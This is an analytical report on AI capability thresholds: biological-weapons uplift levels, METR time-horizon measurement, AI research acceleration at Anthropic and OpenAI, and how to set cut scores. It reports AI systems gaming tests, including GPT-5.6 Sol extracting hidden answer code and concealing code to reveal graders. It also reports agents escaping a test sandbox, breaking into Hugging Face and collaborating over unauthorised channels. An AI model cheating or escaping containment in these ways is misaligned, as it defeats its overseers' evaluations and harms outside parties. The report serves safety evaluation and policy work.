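Anthropic made its first major decision about biological uplift in May 2025, nine months before Hong and colleagues published. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under level 3 (ASL-3). The company added classifiers that block a narrow range of answers related to biological weapons, and it strengthened protections against theft of the model's weights. It accepted that these measures would require some extra computing and occasionally block legitimate requests.

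Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests for CBRN weapons, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a wide range of biology tests, including virology tasks, LAB-Bench and an uplift trial on acquiring weapons.

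Anthropic's policy required the higher safeguards unless the company could determine that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It could not yet do so for Claude Opus 4, so it had to apply them even if the evidence did not show that the model was above the threshold. Anthropic later described the decision as precautionary. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had also decided to strengthen protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had determined that they were necessary. The tests still made a difference for Claude Sonnet 4, which showed smaller gains and which Anthropic released at the same time under the lower level.

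In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That month, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for OpenAI or five other developers, although OpenAI had published a text-based study with human participants in 2024.

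The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a more recent High finding, which OpenAI based on six tests without human participants. The model is designed for life sciences, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. Three of the tests covered troubleshooting, one covered knowledge relevant to biological threats, and two covered designing or assessing proteins and DNA. The model at least matched GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already treated as High, on every test but one.

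OpenAI gave cut scores for the two design tests. It chose 50 percent for the protein test, reasoning that errors accumulate over a project with many steps. For the DNA test it chose an 80 percent win rate against a freely available design method, and the model fell well short. That shortfall doesn't contradict the High finding, since designing DNA has little to do with helping a novice make a known agent. High was a reasonable conclusion given the precedent of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's threshold concerns how much the model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, and none of the six tests measured that.

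Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments, describes Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because its specific, actionable information could save even experts a lot of time. Since CB-1 concerns novices, this reasoning assumes that whatever helps an expert would also help a novice. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that, because a novice may act on mistakes that an expert could discard.

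Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A model can therefore give experts significant uplift and still be below CB-2, as long as it cannot replace their expertise.

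Anthropic again found that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, based mostly on red-teaming. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and calibrating its confidence in its own technical advice. These criteria are sensible, but the finding depends on the opinions of a few specialists. A controlled trial would provide more direct evidence, and Anthropic has listed a virology uplift trial among its tests for ASL-4, the next level above ASL-3. A trial for CB-2 would require enough people with rare expertise to fill two groups.

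## What task-length tests show about dangerous autonomy

People use the phrase "dangerous autonomy" for four different things, which makes it vaguer than the harm covered by company thresholds for biological weapons. A model may be able to finish long tasks alone, such as building a program that would take an engineer a day. It may be able to automate AI research, doing enough of the work of developing new models to speed up progress or make human staff unnecessary. It may be able to copy itself and keep running when people try to shut it down. Or it may act outside its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

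Acting outside instructions is a tendency, while the other three are abilities. A model that can work alone for a week might respect every limit its users set, while a much weaker one might break rules whenever it gets stuck. Ability still affects how much damage a rule-breaking model can do. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) considered current models' limited ability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than their tendencies, but expected tendencies to matter more as models improve.

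The three abilities don't necessarily develop together either. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it treated the automation of AI research and "rogue replication" as separate threats. It judged the model a low-risk step for both, and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes. A low figure like this helps to rule out both threats if they require work that takes people much longer, but a high figure would not establish either one. A model that can debug software for a day may still be unable to rent a server without identity papers or choose a research question worth pursuing.

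### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. The human time indicates how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

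METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the model. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

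METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which in this case falls from near 100 percent success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten to twenty. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

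p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80 percent chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so t must be shorter than h.

A model's time horizon at 80 percent success can be much shorter than its horizon at 50 percent. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two values give the curve a gentle slope (b is about 0.8), so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On the same curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task, which is far longer than either horizon.

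A safety rule should normally use the 50 percent value, because a model that fails half the time can still be dangerous if someone can try again or run many copies. A rule that required 80 percent success on 40-hour tasks would exempt a model that succeeded on 79 percent of them. The 80 percent value makes more sense where one failure ends the attempt, perhaps by alerting security staff, or where a company wants to know whether it can give a model work without checking the results. METR finds similar trends at both levels, so a regulator could use either value by adjusting the number of hours, as long as the rule states which value it uses.

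Retrying helps less than you would expect from the 50 percent success rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, a model would succeed at least once in six tries about 98 percent of the time.

### Too few long tasks

Task-length measurements are less reliable at the lengths that matter most for dangerous autonomy. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take people an estimated eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

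In May, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Locating the 50 percent point on a curve requires many failures as well as successes, so when a model completes almost every task, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 30 hours or 100.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised the test, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

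Errors in the human times are another source of uncertainty. METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without that assumption. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide each horizon by 2.3. A model measured at 20 hours could then have a true horizon of about 9 or 46 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence that horizons are growing quickly than that a particular model is above a given cut score.

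The tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and has a success criterion that software can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR acknowledges the original test's narrow range and extends the comparison to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. None of this work directly tests whether a model could keep operating on its own while people tried to stop it.

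*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of research that a time horizon measured on software tasks does not cover.

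### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 40-hour trigger

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a horizon can depend on one scoring decision. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

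Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a 50 percent horizon of at least 40 hours. The table applies this trigger to METR's three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
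| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The model and its behaviour are the same in every row, so whether the duty applies depends only on the scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

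Lawmakers who wanted such a trigger would have to decide in advance how to count runs in which the model cheated, or a developer could choose the most convenient method after seeing the results. They could also treat a model as below the threshold only if all three estimates were below it. That would be safer for ruling out dangerous autonomy, because a run in which the model took a forbidden shortcut does not show that it was unable to do the task.

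METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable way to decide, but it was expert judgement and made little use of the time horizon.

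The example also shows why a horizon is a poor guide to whether a model will act outside its instructions. METR usually counts each cheating attempt as a failure, so a model that cheats more often gets a lower horizon. Training the model to stop cheating might raise its horizon. Anyone who used the horizon as a general measure of dangerous autonomy would then conclude that the better-behaved model was more dangerous.

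METR reported the model's cheating and its concealment of misbehaviour separately from its time horizon. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behaviour. It said it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Success on real research tasks

Results from work inside AI companies are much weaker than the longest time horizons would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often coding agents succeed on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which the agents succeeded half the time was therefore probably no more than a few hours, well below the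 lowest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The average also combines very different success rates, so a single time horizon for "AI research" would not describe any one job well. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80 percent horizons of about nine minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from general capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect people who are new to a problem, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still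 leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long, which is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messy work.

OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update. If staff began to delegate harder tasks, the measured success rate would understate the models' progress.

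### Measuring the pace of AI progress

A company can avoid having to infer danger from task length by basing its threshold on an effect of AI instead. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more.) By that point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

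To apply this threshold, a company can score each of its models on an index that combines many benchmarks, plot the scores by date, and divide the recent slope by the slope over an earlier period. The Russian report on OpenAI's update allows a rough example. It says OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.2, far from a doubling, although the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

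The company must also work out how much of any acceleration came from AI. Hiring, extra computing power, new data or an unrelated discovery could also speed up progress, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. The company then has to wait long enough to see whether the faster pace lasts.

Anthropic's findings for individual models don't fit this threshold very well. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross it because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research but not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Such comparisons can show that a new model adds no danger, but the pace of research depends on all the models a company uses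 internally and how heavily it uses them. If Mythos 5 were already speeding up Anthropic's research, releasing a weaker model would not change that.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, includes a summary by METR (2026) that partly deals with this problem. METR considered whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five test tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR did not check whether Anthropic complied with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

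The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated AI was speeding up the work by a factor of at least 1.5. That minimum is below the threshold, but the estimate does not rule out a factor of two.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It studied scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. In the findings that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that Anthropic's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its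 threshold. Anthropic had reported in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

The decision could easily depend on how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess is about 80 percent. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. That is below two, but the uncertainty in both estimates is far larger than the difference.

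METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. METR and the economists could both be partly right, because companies also spend money on things other than training compute.

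Outsiders have little evidence for deciding between them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate, which may be the most important number for this threshold.

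A threshold based on an effect still depends on benchmarks. Anthropic's index combines benchmark scores, mainly from well-specified tasks, so "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year. That amounts to two years of progress in one only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one further down. The measurement also comes late. METR published its estimate in November 2026, about 13 months after the index began to rise faster. A test of a new model can give a warning before the company puts it to work, even if the score is less closely connected to the pace of research.

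### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also reported, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

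The index covers Anthropic's actual work, including the messy parts that test designers avoid, and it can show a change before it appears in finished models. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of progress. If the 26 percent of work that AI leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 percent of the original time, and the pace would rise by a factor of only about 1.35 (1/0.74).

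AI can also speed up research without leading much of it. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, and less came from fully autonomous work. METR (2026) had raised this point in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report did not account for the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey because models had saturated most of its autonomy tests.

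Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The ratings could be accurate, but a Claude model might rate another Claude model's work too highly, or misjudge the same things the other model got wrong. If Anthropic switched to a newer rater between February and August, the switch could explain part of the rise.

Anthropic could check for these problems fairly easily by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by using the same rater to score old and new work. It could then publish how closely the ratings agree. Caban recommends panels of raters from different model families. For scores that decide deployment or legal compliance, he proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Until Anthropic publishes something similar, the rise to 26 percent is a good reason to investigate whether research is accelerating,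 but it is too little evidence to settle whether the company has crossed its threshold.

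## False alarms, missed risks and where to set the cut

A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards. Applying them to a model that is really below the threshold is a *false alarm*, and withholding them from one that is really above it is a *missed risk*. Lowering the cut score prevents some missed risks but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Better tests reduce both errors, but where to set the cut also depends on how bad each error would be.

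### Counting both errors

Suppose a regulator tests 20 models and 4 of them are dangerous, though it doesn't know which. A strict cut flags only models that score at least 70 percent. It catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. A looser cut at 50 percent catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest. The table gives averages over many such groups of 20, so the counts include fractions.

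| | Strict cut | Looser cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught (of 4) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Missed risks | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False alarms (of 16) | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| All errors | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Cost if a missed risk costs 50 times a false alarm | 41.6 | 14.8 |

The strict cut produces less than half as many errors as the looser one, so it would be better if all errors were equally harmful. Switching to the looser cut prevents 0.6 missed risks and adds 3.2 false alarms. The looser cut is therefore better if a missed risk does more than 3.2/0.6, or about 5.3, times as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed risk does 50 times as much harm, the looser cut is far better.

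That ratio depends on how many models are dangerous. If only 1 model in 20 were dangerous, the looser cut would be better only above a ratio of about 25. If 1 in 100 were, the ratio would have to exceed 132, so the strict cut would be better even at 50 to 1. Two people who agree on how accurate the test is and how much worse a missed risk is than a false alarm can therefore still choose different cuts if they disagree about how common dangerous models are.

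The cost of a missed risk is also hard to estimate, because a dangerous model without safeguards may never cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion, a missed model has a 1 percent chance of causing one, and a false alarm costs $40 million. The expected cost of a missed model is then $2 billion, or 50 times the cost of a false alarm. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the ratio falls to 5 and the strict cut is slightly better.

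Existing benchmarks don't help much with this part of the decision. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the value judgement from the measurement. A public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and the conditions in which it must work. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. They take this approach from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

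Their demonstration uses an automatic braking system, and the method measures failures under random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. A regulator could not use it to estimate how likely someone is to misuse a model. Still, the separation makes sense for score triggers. Most of the burden of false alarms falls on the developer and most of the harm from missed risks falls on the public, so a developer that sets its own cut has a reason to set it too high.

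### Noise near the cut

Suppose the cut is 50 percent on a test of 40 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent completes 18 tasks on average, but will reach 20 by luck about 32 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 55 percent will fall short about 21 percent of the time. With 400 tasks, the 45 percent model would reach the cut only about 2.5 percent of the time, though realistic tasks at this level of difficulty are expensive to write. These figures assume that success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another.

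Decision-makers often can't see this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

A developer can allow for noise by setting the cut below the success rate it considers dangerous. If danger begins at a true success rate of 50 percent, and the developer wants no more than a 5 percent chance of missing a model at that level, it has to act when a model completes at least 15 tasks on a 40-task benchmark. A model with a true rate of only 30 percent would then cause a false alarm about 19 percent of the time.

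Even a model that fails all 40 tasks in a benchmark could have a true success rate of about 7 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. That may be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once.

### Why scores come out too low

Adding tasks to a benchmark can't correct an error that shifts every result in the same direction. Some developers may lower scores deliberately, but weak elicitation can also lower them unintentionally.

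Refusals are the simplest example of how a score can understate a model's ability. If a model could complete 60 percent of the tasks but refuses a quarter of them, spread evenly across easy and hard tasks, it scores 45 percent. When OpenAI tested whether users could get around its models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited hacking help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If a tester counted refusals as failures, Astra could score at most 8.5 percent on those requests and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 41 percent, even though Astra is better at hacking.

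The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to distinguish a model's refusal to do a task from its inability to do it. It also notes that a benchmark may be uninformative for an early-stage model that has not yet been fine-tuned, or trained further to make it more useful. A low score early in development is therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

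Levy and Perl cite Stanovsky and colleagues' finding that small changes in a prompt's wording switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. At that rate, rewording the prompts in a 40-task test would change a model's responses to 2 to 8 tasks. Some changes would cancel out, but even two could decide the result if the model's score was near the cut.

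A small computing budget also lowers scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents mainly responsible for the July break-in used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. They also shared findings across test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI thinks this could have taken them well beyond what any single agent could achieve, though it doesn't estimate the gain. A test of one isolated agent with an ordinary budget would probably have understated what the models could do together.

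Testers also need time to find the prompts and tools that work best. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an estimate that independent evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have as little as five days. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, so its result may not reflect how it behaves there.

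### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

After testing, a developer may still not know whether a model is above the threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" policy, the developer treats the model as if it is until there is good evidence otherwise. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had done it in earlier decisions about biology.

The policy lowers the cut from the score at which a model is probably dangerous to the score at which it might be. The gap between those scores is a safety margin, which has to allow for noise, weak elicitation and any improvement in the model before the next test.

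Future improvement is hard to allow for. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) uses an index of hacking tests on which Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the previous trend. A developer's margin based on that trend would have been too small.

Developers can also take precautions instead of running an expensive test. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which the developer first compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for specific skills that experts think most attackers lack. If the model has those skills, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or run a more realistic simulation of the threat, such as an uplift trial. Adding safeguards immediately avoids waiting for the simulation, which the developer can still run afterwards.

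This argument is strong when the harm is irreversible, because a developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later but can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack. Elicitation can always improve, so a score near the cut also deserves more suspicion than its margin of error alone would justify. With Astra, the policy put the extra restrictions in place 25 days earlier than waiting for a Critical finding would have.

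The policy also caused substantial delays. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed some of that work too. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some training to the Hugging Face incident, so that pause shouldn't be counted as a delay caused by the Astra finding.

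False alarms can also disrupt users' work. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had already concluded that Astra was Critical, but users would face the same restrictions after a false alarm.

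A false alarm can make everyone less safe if it keeps a capable model from defenders. Epoch AI expects that the most capable models have so far helped cybersecurity overall, probably because access to them was limited, and points to a large increase in the number of serious flaws disclosed and fixed. Without such a model, some of those flaws could stay open. Restricting one company's model also protects people only until other developers catch up. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, is about as capable as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier.

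Staff and governments who see many false alarms might also reasonably start to ignore warnings. In the 20-model example, a third of the strict cut's alarms are false, compared with 56 percent of the looser cut's. If only 1 model in 20 were dangerous, 86 percent of the looser cut's alarms would be false.

Perhaps the best objection to the policy is that developers can rule out fewer dangers as models improve, and eventually they might treat every new model as above the threshold whatever its scores. "Cannot rule out" also leaves the developer to decide how much doubt is enough. These problems are less serious if the developer states in advance what evidence would lift the restrictions and sets a date for reviewing them. A developer can tolerate more false alarms if each one lasts a month rather than a year.

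### Was the Hugging Face incident a missed risk?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, with their refusals reduced to measure their maximum ability. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model.

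Several critics thought the models had reached Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that this was the plain reading. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

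A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. Johnson acknowledged that the flaws in this incident might not have covered every severity, and two companies' systems are hardly "many". The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The incident fits this description better, though the framework doesn't specify how well defended the target must be.

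The case against GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is weaker than the case against the unreleased model. OpenAI's August account attributes the main break-in to the unreleased model, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data to a public page. The incident was also a group effort. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised channel. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify whether a model counts as Critical if only a large group of its agents can carry out the attack.

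Epoch AI argues, however, that earlier tests and expert assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol had already made such an attack unsurprising. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, had found that the model discovered new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. A High rating might be defensible on this evidence, but anyone who read the results would have known that the model could do serious damage.

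The incident was therefore not clearly a missed risk in the sense of a wrong capability finding, though it may have been one for the unreleased model. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, it called Astra the first model to receive that designation, so it had not rated the unreleased model Critical.

Most of the failure was in how the model behaved, which the rating did not measure. OpenAI later built simulated tests in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra has the higher danger rating. The results show that a more capable model can behave better, but they are limited evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere because OpenAI was testing its own model.

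Behaviour also varied when the model stayed the same. In another test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software it uses with its models in ChatGPT. During the incident, some agents recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to join in, and no single capability score could have predicted which ones would refuse.

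A Critical rating might still have helped, because the break-in happened during internal testing, when a High rating requires fewer safeguards. Nolan reports that the High level also calls for protections against misbehaviour when a company uses a model heavily in its own research. In February, critics claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply these protections to an earlier model. The company replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which would make even protections against misbehaviour depend on a finding about the model's abilities.

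ExploitGym was one of the tests OpenAI used to decide which safeguards its models needed. Protections added only after a model is scored cannot make the test itself safe. Developers should therefore isolate and monitor any potentially dangerous model before they remove its refusals, whatever its current rating.

OpenAI also had warnings unrelated to the rating. An internal team had noticed agents using the unauthorised channel and the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

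OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during testing or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour), even if the model isn't rated Critical. A lower trigger makes sense for monitoring than for a pause, because monitoring uses extra computing power but lets the work continue. In the 20-model example, if a missed risk were five times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the strict cut would be slightly better for deciding when to pause. If unnecessary monitoring were half as bad as an unnecessary pause, a missed risk would be ten times as bad as unnecessary monitoring, and the looser cut would be better for deciding when to monitor.

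## Saturated and contaminated trigger tests

A cut score that works for one generation of models can be useless for the next. As models improve, a test reaches *saturation* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which can raise its score without raising its ability. OpenAI faced both problems when it was deciding whether Astra was Critical for cybersecurity.

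### Why rule-outs fail before rankings

Suppose any model above a capability threshold would score at least 60 percent on a test. A model that scores 40 percent must then be below the threshold, but one that scores 65 or 95 percent could be above or below it. Once a model scores 60 percent, the test can no longer rule out that it has crossed the threshold, even though the test still ranks models correctly until scores bunch up near 100.

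Losing a ranking also matters less than losing a rule-out. If two models score 98 and 99 percent, a customer may not know which is better, but either would probably do the job. A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous capability may have to restrict a harmless model or pay for a much more expensive investigation.

ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, still separates stronger models from weaker ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised hacking model, scored 48.5 percent and its predecessor scored 32.1 percent. But OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, so a model can evidently fail about half of ExploitGym and still be above the Critical threshold.

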